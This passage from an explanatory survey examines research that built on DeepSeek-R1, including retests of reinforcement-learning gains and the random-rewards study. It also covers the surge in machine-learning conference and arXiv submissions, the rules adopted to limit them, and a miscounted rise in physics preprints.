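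DeepSeek had published the scoring method, called GRPO, in 2024, but researchers rushed to build on it only after R1 showed how well it could work and came with smaller models they could try it on.

### From TinyZero to DAPO

| Date in 2025 | Work | Days since R1 |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 0 |
| January 24 | TinyZero | 4 |
| January 28 | Hugging Face's Open-R1 project makes the news | 8 |
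| January 31 | s1 | 11 |
| February 10 | Open-R1 releases 220,000 maths examples | 21 |
| March 18 | DAPO | 57 |
| May 26 | Open-R1 completes the first of three planned steps | 126 |

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied R1-Zero's method to a small model playing Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, at a reported cost of under $30. It reproduced the method on a toy problem, which is far from reproducing R1.

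Open-R1 was more ambitious: Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, wanted to rebuild the whole process and publish every part, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025). Hugging Face's project page, *Open R1*, lists three steps: copy the smaller models, copy R1-Zero, and then train a reasoning model from a base model through several stages. The first step took four months. The resulting model scored higher than DeepSeek's equivalent on AIME (52.7% to 51.3%) but lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems (89.0% to 93.5%). The page does not list the other two steps as complete.

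The 1,000 training examples for s1 originally came from Google's Gemini, though the table makes the paper look like a quick response to R1. A revised version in February used R1's reasoning. DAPO, from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, built on GRPO. Among other changes, it skips problems where the solutions in the group are all correct or all wrong.

DeepSeek's published method made R1 easier to study, and the details it left out also gave researchers something to publish. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note that the company withheld its training data and many settings. They describe eight projects that built their own sets of reasoning examples, ranging in size from 817 to 1.4 million.

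The number of papers that build on R1 is harder to count. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) had listed eight algorithms by April as building on R1's recipe, but at least one dates from 2024 and so can't have. *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models*, by Hugging Face researcher Lewis Tunstall (2025), reports that Hugging Face hosted about 2,500 derivatives of DeepSeek's R1 models by May 7, or 23 for every day since the release. Many were probably compressed copies that run on smaller computers. Like the list of named GANs, this count is a poor measure of how many new ideas there were.

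### Gains within the noise

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many of these models under the same conditions. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. A model's answers also depend on a random seed, a number that determines the random choices it makes as it generates text. When only the seed changed, scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, yet researchers often reported a single run.

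For the main comparison, the team averaged ten runs on each AIME test and used the best settings it could find for each model. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | None (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3% | 27.0% |
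| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | None (starting point) | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| s1.1 | Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| OpenThinker | Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning | 30.5% | 26.0% |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some benchmarks, but in the retest none of the three models was significantly better than the one it started from. Hochlehnert and his colleagues concluded that among the models trained this way from R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR had clearly improved. That conclusion seems a little too strict, because FastCuRL did about as well as DeepScaleR on the 2024 AIME problems and slightly better on three of the other four benchmarks, though it gained less on the newer AIME.

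Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from a base model. Open Reasoner Zero, which was trained this way, beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on five of six benchmarks, but most other models trained this way did not.

Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning gave larger gains than reinforcement learning, and those gains carried over to the 2025 problems. But the two methods had different starting points. The 1.5B model had already learned from 800,000 of DeepSeek's examples before reinforcement learning began, so the easiest improvements were probably gone.

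### Random rewards

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues published *Spurious Rewards*, in which they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular model for this research, with GRPO but replaced the correct rewards with worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Rule for giving a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 points |
| The answer matches the model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
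| The answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| The answer is in a box | 13.8 points |

With Qwen models, rewards assigned by coin flip, which carry no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. These random rewards generally had no effect on Llama and OLMo, two other model families, or made them worse. Even with Qwen, correct rewards were clearly better on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models' training data.

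Shao and colleagues suggested that training had brought out something Qwen could already do. Qwen often reasons by writing code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers that used code from 65% to over 90%. The increase in code use can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, using code in 90% of answers would add about 8 percentage points, and using it in every answer would add 11.5.

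Some of the rest may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and argued that most had understated how good their models were before training. Hochlehnert's team had measured the same Qwen model at 64.3% on MATH-500. From that starting point, the gain would be about 6.5 points with random rewards and 14 with correct ones. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different settings. Prabhu also worked on both the reply and the higher measurement. If the comparison holds, much of the original gain came from learning to answer in the expected format.

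Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025) found that Qwen could complete many MATH-500 questions from their opening words. It also found that on newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced the effect to parts of the network that retrieve memorised answers.

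Shao and colleagues also offered an explanation based on clipping, which in GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability. They gave it more prominence when they revised the paper in February 2026. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so if it is 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argued that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are and extracts no useful signal from the rewards.

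These explanations can all be partly true. They also support the original paper's advice to test new methods on more than one family of models. The paper appeared as a poster at ICML 2026, about a year after the preprint, and by then other researchers had published several rounds of replies.

### Faster to copy than to check

| | LLaMA | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| First well-known follow-on work | Alpaca, after 17 days | TinyZero, after 4 days |
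| Its stated cost | Under $600 | Under $30 |
| First large check | Gudibande and colleagues, after 90 days | Hochlehnert and colleagues, after 79 days |

The time to the first follow-on work fell by three quarters between the two releases, but the first large check of such work took about as long, coming 73 days after Alpaca and 75 days after TinyZero. Two cases can't establish a trend, and TinyZero was a less ambitious project than Alpaca. Still, running many models three to ten times on each of six benchmarks takes longer than fine-tuning one model. In the meantime, other teams had built on gains that later shrank.

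Follow-on work was cheap in both cases because someone else had already paid for the base model. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's extra training at $294,000, excluding earlier experiments on a smaller model. R1's base model had cost about $5.6 million, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). DeepScaleR, which started from one of DeepSeek's smaller models, cost about $4,500, according to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

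Later work did not support the claim that a few hundred dollars of training could match ChatGPT, or many of the small gains from reinforcement learning reported in early 2025. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers continued to work, at least for mathematics. This fits what Gudibande and colleagues had found with factual questions, where imitation worked once the examples covered the skill being tested. R1's answers also included the reasoning, which ChatGPT's mostly had not, and the base models were better by 2025.

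## Submissions to machine-learning conferences, 2013 to 2027

Few machine-learning papers are retested as thoroughly as LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 were. For most, the main outside check is conference review, in which a few other researchers read the paper and advise whether to accept it. Submissions have grown much faster than the number of volunteer reviewers.

### From one deadline to the next

Authors first register their names, a title and an abstract, and upload the full paper about a week later. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) describes the review process that follows. The conference matches each anonymous paper with reviewers, who assess and score it. The authors then see all the reviews at once and reply, and reviewers can change their scores. Finally, an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews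 and decides whether to accept the paper.

ICLR 2027 scheduled reviews for November 5, followed by two weeks of discussion with authors and four weeks for reviewers and area chairs to settle the decisions. The schedule allowed 82 days from deadline to decision, down from 120 a year earlier, when ICLR had far fewer papers.

The calendar makes it easy for authors to send a rejected paper straight to another conference. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives ICML's next deadline as January 22. That is five weeks after ICLR's decisions are due. NeurIPS scheduled its 2026 decisions for the day before ICLR's deadline, so authors it rejected could submit to ICLR the next day if they had registered an abstract there the week before.

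Fixed deadlines bunch a field's output. All 19,525 valid submissions to ICLR 2026 were due on the same day; spread over a year, they would have averaged 53 a day. A team that isn't quite ready has to either wait months or submit what it has. Kim and colleagues describe authors who knowingly submit incomplete work to get free comments, a practice they call "review shopping". The bunching is also hard on reviewers, because many have their own papers at the same conference.

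### The growth in submissions

| Conference | Earlier | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 67 (2013) | about 7,300 | 11,603 | 19,525 | about 56,000 |
| ICML | 5,513 (2021) | 9,473 | 12,107 | 24,661 | – |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | about 15,700 | 21,575 | – | – |

ICML's submissions slightly more than doubled in the four years to 2025, then doubled again in 2026. The true rise was probably a little smaller, because the 2025 count, according to an official email reproduced in *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, leaves out desk-rejected papers, which the chairs turn down without a full review. ICLR grew by 68% in 2026 and seems to have nearly tripled in 2027. Growth was slower at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, where submissions rose 24% to 16,092 in 2026, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+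 Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

According to a table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, ICLR 2027 received 55,972 submissions, more than all the conference's earlier years combined. Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) reposted the table and rounded the figure up to 60,000.

### What a submission count includes

ICML 2026 received 24,661 main-track submissions and accepted 6,552, according to its official fact sheet (ICML, 2026). Ben Recht's essay *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* gives a much higher total of over 33,000 submissions.

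The lower number, 24,661, fits better with another official figure. ICML's chairs rejected 497 papers for their authors' conduct as reviewers, and *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) puts this at about 2% of all submissions. The 497 papers are 2.0% of 24,661 but 1.5% of 33,000.

The higher number probably counts every entry that authors opened in the submission system, including unfinished ones. ICLR had a similar gap in 2026. Submission numbers were approaching 27,000, according to the forum post *ICLR 2026*, but the conference had only 19,525 valid papers, or 72% of that number. At ICML the ratio was 75%. Some of the missing entries may have come from teams that registered an abstract as a backup and then got into another conference.

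Zhou's count for ICLR 2027 may shrink in the same way. If 72% of the 55,972 are valid papers, the real total would be about 40,000, still double the year before.

Main-track submissions to NeurIPS appear to have grown by about 38% in 2025, from 15,671 to 21,575. The 2025 figure counts valid submissions and comes from the forum post *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*. The 2024 figure is the commonly used total of 17,491 minus 1,820 submissions to a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which that total seems to include. The result is consistent with the "more than 15,000" in FrenchWeb's *NeurIPS 2026*. People often compare the 2025 figure with the full 17,491, which puts growth at about 23%.

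Counts of valid submissions include many papers that never reach a decision. Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics*, for example, counts withdrawn and desk-rejected papers along with accepted and rejected ones. At ICLR 2026, authors withdrew 5,042 papers and the chairs desk-rejected 779, according to ICLR. ICLR reports an acceptance rate of 27.4%, based on all valid submissions, but the 5,355 accepted papers were 38.9% of the 13,763 that got a decision.

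### One paper, 2.4 submissions

The same paper can appear in the totals of several conferences, so adding up submissions overstates how many papers researchers write. Let a be the share of submissions that conferences accept, and r the chance that authors resubmit a paper after a rejection. After each submission, the chance that another follows is r(1 − a), the chance of a rejection times the chance of trying again. Every paper has a first submission, a fraction r(1 − a) have a second, the square of that fraction have a third, and so on. The average number of submissions per paper is the sum of this series:

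1 + r(1 − a) + [r(1 − a)]² + … = 1 / (1 − r(1 − a))

If conferences accept 27% of submissions and researchers resubmit a rejected paper 80% of the time, each paper is submitted an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.73) times, or about 2.4. At that rate, 24,000 submissions would represent only about 10,000 papers. Conferences would eventually accept about 6,500 of them, even though they reject 73% of submissions.

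The result depends heavily on the assumed 80%. The average is 1.6 if authors resubmit half of their rejected papers and 3.7 if they resubmit all of them.

The formula holds even if some papers are more likely to be accepted than others, because a fraction r of the rejected papers returns each round, whichever papers those are. However, it requires the total number of submissions to stay level from round to round. In a growing field, the returning papers come from an earlier, smaller round. If submissions grow by 30% a round, there are about 1.8 submissions for every new paper.

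*Science Utopia?* (2026) simulated ten years of research, with language models as the researchers, and got a result close to the formula's. When the models could resubmit papers, they produced 6,040 new papers and 13,952 submissions, or 2.3 submissions per paper. Without resubmission, they produced slightly more papers (6,566) but needed less than half as many reviews. Real authors may resubmit more or less often than the simulated ones.

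Resubmission can't explain much of the recent growth. If the totals count each paper 2.4 times every year, they are too high but grow at the right rate. Resubmission makes growth look faster only when that multiplier rises, for instance because conferences become stricter. ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27% between 2025 and 2026. With the same 80% chance of resubmission, a fall of that size would eventually add about 10% to submissions, but ICLR's submissions rose by 68%.

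### The cost of borderline papers

Papers with a low chance of acceptance use far more of reviewers' time if their authors keep resubmitting them. At four reviews per submission, a paper with a 90% chance of acceptance each time receives between four and five reviews on average before it is accepted, while a paper with a 20% chance receives 20.

*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which authors choose between a prestigious conference and a safe outlet, such as arXiv. Reviewers in the model make mistakes, so a paper slightly below the bar will eventually get in if its authors keep resubmitting it. Resubmitted borderline papers account for much of the reviewing. To keep weak papers out, the conference has to set its bar above the quality it wants. A more prestigious conference has to raise its bar further, because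 authors will put up with more rejections to get in.

In the model, adding more reviews per paper helped little, and going beyond three rarely improved the outcome. Better reviews helped a great deal, as did authors who could judge their own work accurately. Limiting resubmissions or passing on old reviews saved some effort, though sometimes very little.

A shortage of good reviewers is partly self-perpetuating because it leads to more submissions that need review. Overworked reviewers make more mistakes, and ICML has warned that noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky.

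### Too few reviewers

The 13,763 decisions at ICLR 2026 were based on 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, who wrote a little over four each on average. ICLR (2026) lists more reviewers, 21,674, perhaps because some signed up but wrote no reviews. That count is 18% higher than in 2025, while submissions rose 68%. The conference roughly doubled its area chairs, from 823 to 1,634. If ICLR 2027 has 40,000 valid papers and each needs four reviews, the same 18,054 people would have to write almost nine each.

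Conferences now recruit reviewers from among their authors. For 2027, ICLR requires at least one qualified author of each paper to sign up for three or more reviews, and anyone with three or more papers must write at least six. To qualify, a person needs one accepted paper at any of 25 listed conferences and journals. Each paper uses four reviews, but its authors may contribute only three, or none if no author qualifies.

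About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author on the final reviewing committee, according to a blog post by ICLR's chairs. Some of these papers probably had authors who were qualified to review but didn't serve. The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of the group, and the rest got in at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. These figures imply that roughly 12% of the group got in, compared with 31% of other submissions. That would still be over 450 papers, and the chairs say that many of them were excellent.

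The figures don't quite match, because a quarter of 20% of 19,525 is 976 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections ICLR reported for all valid submissions. The chairs may have also counted papers removed for breaking the formatting rules.

Finding enough reviewers doesn't guarantee good reviews. Kim and colleagues found that about 17% of the top 20 research keywords at a major AI conference change each year, so even specialists struggle to keep up. They also point out that a careless review can get a paper rejected while the reviewer faces no consequences.

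Kim and colleagues propose letting authors grade their reviewers. A conference would first release only the summary, strengths and questions from each review. Authors would rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper before seeing the weaknesses and score, so they could not take revenge for a low score. Reviewers with good ratings would earn badges to display on their academic profiles. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers might respond by padding the list of strengths. The scheme also would not reduce the number of submissions, which they consider the main reason reviews have got worse and one that no reform of reviewing can fix.

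### ICLR's limits on authors

To try to slow submissions, ICLR is limiting each author to 20 papers for 2027. Only one of those can lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. In practice, the second rule limits newcomers to one paper unless they work with someone more experienced. If authors are still over a limit at the deadline, ICLR rejects excess papers at random until everyone is within it.

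The chairs justify the newcomer limit by saying that much of the recent growth has come from papers whose authors don't review other submissions. In 2026, about 40% of these papers had authors who submitted several of them. The chairs also blame AI tools for making it easy to produce something that looks like a paper.

The limit of 20 papers per author mainly supports the newcomer rule. Without it, one qualified person could add their name to hundreds of newcomers' papers. The limit will hardly reduce the total by itself, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 papers in 2026. The chairs say they find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they chose a high limit because introducing a lower one at short notice could have hurt junior researchers whose supervisors expect to be co-authors of everything.

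The chairs also admit that some people will be worse off. An established scientist from another field counts as a newcomer if none of their papers appeared at a listed venue. A junior researcher may have several good papers waiting because careless reviewers rejected them last year. The newcomer rule also makes a qualified co-author valuable, which gives senior researchers a reason to offer their names on work they didn't do. The chairs have asked people to report such offers. They think most authors would have been worse off if the system had stayed the same.

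### Who loses a place under a flat cap

Random rejection removes more papers than necessary. If two professors each have 21 papers, including one they wrote together, rejecting the shared paper brings both within the limit, but a random draw will usually remove two different papers. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) proposes using optimisation to choose which papers to reject, so that as many as possible are kept within the limit. In tests on 11 years of ICLR submissions, this avoided up to 19% of unnecessary rejections.

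A cap on papers per author can hurt co-authors no matter which papers are dropped. If a professor is on 25 papers by 25 different students and the cap is 20, five students lose their place, even if each submitted only one paper. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) raises this objection to flat caps in general. CVPR allows 25 papers per author, and the database conference VLDB allows 12 a year. IJCAI, a general AI conference, instead charges $100 per submission and waives the fee when none of the authors has another paper there.

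A flat cap also counts a paper the same whether it has one author or ten, although ten authors share the responsibility for the reviewing it needs. If a paper with n authors instead counted as 1/n of a submission for each of them, anyone could double their allowance by doubling the number of names on every paper. Shah proposes a count that falls more slowly as authors are added, and the journal TMLR has adopted a version of it.

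### Quotas at a journal without deadlines

TMLR avoids the rush before a deadline, but its capacity was limited from the start. In *TMLR is now accepting submissions*, the journal said that its 150 or so editors and 1,500 reviewers could handle 150 papers a month, and that it would rather close temporarily than overload them. The limit came from the number of editors, who each handle 12 papers a year by default, or one a month, according to TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

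At these workloads, the journal has to recruit editors and reviewers in proportion to its submissions. If it received 800 papers a month, it would need 800 editors. It would also need 4,800 reviewers, assuming three reviews per paper and six papers a year per reviewer.

TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* now give each author a yearly budget of 2. A paper with a authors costs each of them

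cost = 1 / (1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … + 1/a^p)

where p sets how quickly the cost falls as authors are added. TMLR's settings work out to a p of about 0.54. People who review or edit for the journal get twice the budget.

| Authors per paper | Papers a year | Papers a year for reviewers and editors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 9 | 18 |

The formula comes from a model of how researchers share credit, in which the lead author of a paper gets 1 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a) of it. When p is 1, adding names reduces the amount a paper takes from each author's allowance exactly as fast as it reduces the lead author's credit, so the lead author gains nothing. TMLR chose a lower value, which favors large teams but is easier to exploit. Someone who leads nine papers with nine authors each earns 3.2 papers' worth of credit in this model, against 2 for someone who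 writes alone. However, each added author also uses up part of their own allowance. TMLR counts desk-rejected papers too, so submitting a hopeless paper still reduces its authors' allowances.

### ICML and thin slices

ICML has targeted a different practice, submitting many papers that are small variations on one theme. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, calls these papers "thinly sliced contributions". Under the 2026 rules, an author's submissions on related topics must cite and discuss one another, and the author must attach anonymous copies for reviewers. Reviewers can then see how much each paper adds to the others. The chairs explained that many submissions burden reviewers without necessarily advancing the field.

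ICML can reject every other submission by any of the offending paper's authors, including group leaders who knew nothing about the violation. The chairs presented this as a reason for leaders to check what is submitted under their names. A student can lose an unrelated paper because one of those leaders is a coauthor. ICML also restricts large groups by requiring every submission to have a qualified author who agrees to review. One person can fill that role for at most two papers, so a lab with ten submissions needs at least five qualified reviewers.

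Some researchers think conferences are solving the wrong problem. Recht argues that each new rule makes reviewing more mechanical, and that people tend to hand mechanical work to language models. Program committees in computer science used to be small groups that met to discuss every paper, but he thinks they have become bureaucracies whose verdicts are "already meaningless". Hiemstra suggested that conferences could invite speakers instead of taking submissions, which would also let them invite more women and more researchers from poorer countries.

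A young researcher who had started out in India replied to Recht's essay that the big conferences were still the highest honour open to people without money or large computers. Recht's verdict left the researcher feeling "broken", but they blamed bureaucrats who exploit the system, rather than its critics, for shutting out people with few resources.

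## AI-written papers and limits on submissions, 2024 to 2026

arXiv's moderators have had much more work since 2024. Monthly submissions nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports these figures and announces new limits on authors. More than two thirds of the increase came in the second year, judging by the September 2025 figure in a Polish news report, RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*

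| September | Submissions | Yearly growth since the row above | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | – | – |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% | 7.5 years |
| 2025 | 26,646 | 30% | 2.7 years |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 51% | 1.7 years |

September 2026 was an unusual month, though. Submissions for January to September were 30% higher than a year earlier, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints*. Without September, the rise was about 27%. Part of the September jump may come from ICLR, whose submissions nearly tripled. Its deadline was September 25, and many authors post a preprint around the time they submit.

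arXiv's general AI category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026, while other categories doubled, according to Avasthi (2026). These figures can't all be exact, because arXiv as a whole slightly less than doubled. If cs.AI had 5% of submissions in 2024 and grew sixfold, the other categories could have grown by only about 75%. The cs.AI figure may also include papers cross-listed from other categories.

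arXiv relies on about 300 volunteer moderators, according to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, so the September total came to about 135 papers each. It also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Some papers take only a glance to reject. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who helped run arXiv's editorial side, described a four-page paper with fifty subsections, some of them empty. But somebody still has to glance at it.

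### Four new rules in a year

arXiv began with the papers that are easiest to generate. Surveys of other people's work and position papers (the academic version of an opinion piece) need no experiments or proofs. On October 31, 2025, as Singh (2025) notes, arXiv tightened its rules for both in computer science. Authors now had to show that a journal or conference had accepted the paper after peer review. The section was getting hundreds of surveys a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to the news site 404 Media. arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of old rules. Moderators had previously let in surveys of academic interest by known researchers.

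On January 21, 2026, arXiv stopped endorsing first-time submitters just because they had a university email address, so an established author now has to vouch for them. Wijers described the change as a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026).

On May 14, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. A moderator flags the paper, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the authors can appeal (ETV Bharat, 2026). The evidence must be "incontrovertible", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover chatbot note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. ETV Bharat reports that after the ban, an author's new papers must all pass peer review before they can go on arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN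 Courier (2026) that this peer-review requirement applies only in some cases and typically ends after three such papers.

The ban can catch only careless authors. A Columbia University audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, reported by The Next Web, found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. At the later rate, about 146 of arXiv's September submissions would have contained one. The true rate on arXiv could be quite different, but even if it were ten times as high, rejecting every paper with a fabricated reference would have cut the total by less than 4%. Research-integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Sigurðsson also pointed out that detection tools don't stay useful for long, because the models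 change and authors adapt.

The fourth rule, in effect since October 1, 2026, limits each person to two arXiv submissions per calendar month across all categories. A paper counts against the person who uploads it, not the co-authors. Rejected papers count because they take up moderators' time, but papers withdrawn before arXiv announces them do not. A separate limit of three papers under moderation at once dates from 2024, according to the Russian news outlet The Insider.

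### A record month under the cap

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap and a new record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, or 1% more per day. One month can't show whether the cap slowed the growth, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But it was never likely to reduce the total much. At two papers each, 21,076 people are enough to submit 42,152, and the cap has no effect on anyone who posts one or two a month.

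Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defended the cap mainly as a matter of fairness. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), he said that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up much of the moderators' time, so other people's good papers can wait days or weeks. arXiv also complained about papers of very narrow scope and about authors who split one study into several papers. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could write independent papers, and moderators restricted the few who far exceeded it.

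Cutts thinks a slower pace might be good for science, and compares the cap with a pen-pal app that delays each letter based on the distance it has to travel. Because Cutts couldn't quickly send a correction, each letter had to be worth the wait. A cap may similarly make an author choose more carefully which of five ideas to write up. But when an author has to hold back a finished result until next month, readers who need it have to wait too.

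Avasthi argues that the cap mostly affects the wrong people, and that if a small share of authors cause the problem, arXiv could restrict those authors instead. Under the cap, Avasthi says, a business that sells fake papers can rotate its submitters, while a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back. But the lab can rotate submitters too. arXiv's guidance tells co-authors to coordinate who submits, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to rotate submitters. Among honest authors, the cap mainly affects people who work alone, such as a student who wants to post several thesis chapters.

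Avasthi, who disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had organised the post from a rant, also objects to the idea that a preprint should be complete and polished. A failed experiment or a single figure with its data can help another lab months before a full paper would. Avasthi would rather use software to screen submissions. Authors would attach their raw data, code and version history, and programs would run checks such as whether the reported statistics match the data. This would help against papers with no actual research behind them, but would do less about an agent that runs a real but pointless experiment and keeps perfect records.

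### How much of the writing comes from AI

Most of these arguments assume that AI tools caused the surge. One way to test this is to look for signs of AI in the text. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Usage in Scientific Papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the fact that language models favour certain words. If such a word becomes much more common across a whole field, models have probably written or edited some of the text. Let f be how often the word appears in a set of papers, h its rate in human writing and m its rate in text that a model has modified. Then

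f = (1 − α)h + αm

where α is the share of modified text. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of modified ones and 3% of all sentences in this year's papers, α is 20%. The real method combines many words. It gave estimates of up to 22% for computer science by September 2024, and up to 9% for mathematics. But it can't tell whether a model invented the argument or corrected the grammar.

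The share has probably grown since then. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, found signs of AI writing in 25–50% of working papers by summer 2026. Goldsmith-Pinkham, an economist, had argued in June that the number of economics papers had not risen sharply. By late September the number of working papers was growing substantially, but the available figures for submissions showed less growth.

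Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests that AI researchers gained many new questions along with the new tools, while economists mostly gained the tools. Economists also have to present and defend their work to colleagues, which makes it harder to submit a paper they barely understand. When an interviewer questioned the teams behind ten desk-rejected ICLR submissions, only one team could answer everything. The rest struggled or never completed an interview. Researchers with desk-rejected papers aren't typical, but the interviews suggest that some people submit work they can't explain.

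Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied whether researchers post more papers after they start using AI. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that appeared to be written with help from a language model, and compared adopters with similar authors who showed no such signs. Adopters posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over 50% more on bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences).

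These estimates don't prove that AI caused the extra papers. Researchers may start using a language model just when they have a lot to write up, and the detector has more chances to find AI use by an author who posts more papers. The effect is also too small to explain the recent surge. Even if AI use on arXiv had gone from zero in September 2024 to universal by September 2026, a gain of a third would have raised submissions by 33%, but they rose by 96%. However, the data stop in mid-2024, before agents could run experiments and draft whole papers, so today's tools may well have a larger effect.

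### A false surge in physics

In February 2026 the mathematical physicist Peter Woit thought that AI-written papers had begun to flood theoretical physics. In *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026), he searched arXiv's high-energy theory category, hep-th, and found 780 papers for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025, a rise of 53%.

The search used the date of each paper's latest version, so a paper posted in 2020 and corrected in December 2025 counted as a December 2025 paper. After a commenter, Jerry Ling, pointed this out, Woit added counts by original submission date.

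| December | By latest version | By original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 634 | 800 |
| 2023 | 684 | 811 |
| 2024 | 780 | 815 |
| 2025 | 1,192 | 855 |

When papers were counted by their original date, the increase from 2024 to 2025 was only 5%. Revisions had inflated the increase by moving papers from older months to recent ones.

Ling also told Philip Chang about the post. In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Chang explains that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code confirmed Woit's first figures within minutes. Chang then noticed the other date option and had the agent repeat the searches, and most of the apparent doubling disappeared. The analysis still treated a recent surge in revisions as real and speculated that authors were using AI to revise their papers.

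Fowlie (2026) was sceptical, and wrote a simulation with no underlying trend. Authors post about 250 papers a month for five years and revise each one about six months later, with random variation in both the number of papers and the delay. Searching by latest version at the end of the five years still produces a surge.

The size of the surge can be worked out from these settings. The count for any month includes about 250 papers whose revisions arrived that month. It also includes the month's own papers that are still waiting for a revision. For a month that is j months before the search,

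expected count = 250 + 250 × P(delay > j)

where P(delay > j) is the chance that a revision takes more than j months. Almost every paper from the latest month is still waiting, so that month's count is nearly double.

| Months before the search | New papers | Count by latest version |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 250 | 252 |
| 9 | 250 | 271 |
| 6 | 250 | 348 |
| 3 | 250 | 462 |
| 0 | 250 | 499 |

Someone who repeated the search a year later would find that the old surge had disappeared and a new one had appeared. Some real authors never revise their papers and others revise them within days, which is probably why the false rise was smaller in hep-th than in the simulation.

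Counting papers by arXiv identifier avoids this problem, because the identifier stays the same through every revision. However, the month in the identifier can be later than the month of submission, according to *Availability of submissions*. arXiv's own monthly totals count papers when they first arrive, so revisions can't explain the doubling since 2024.

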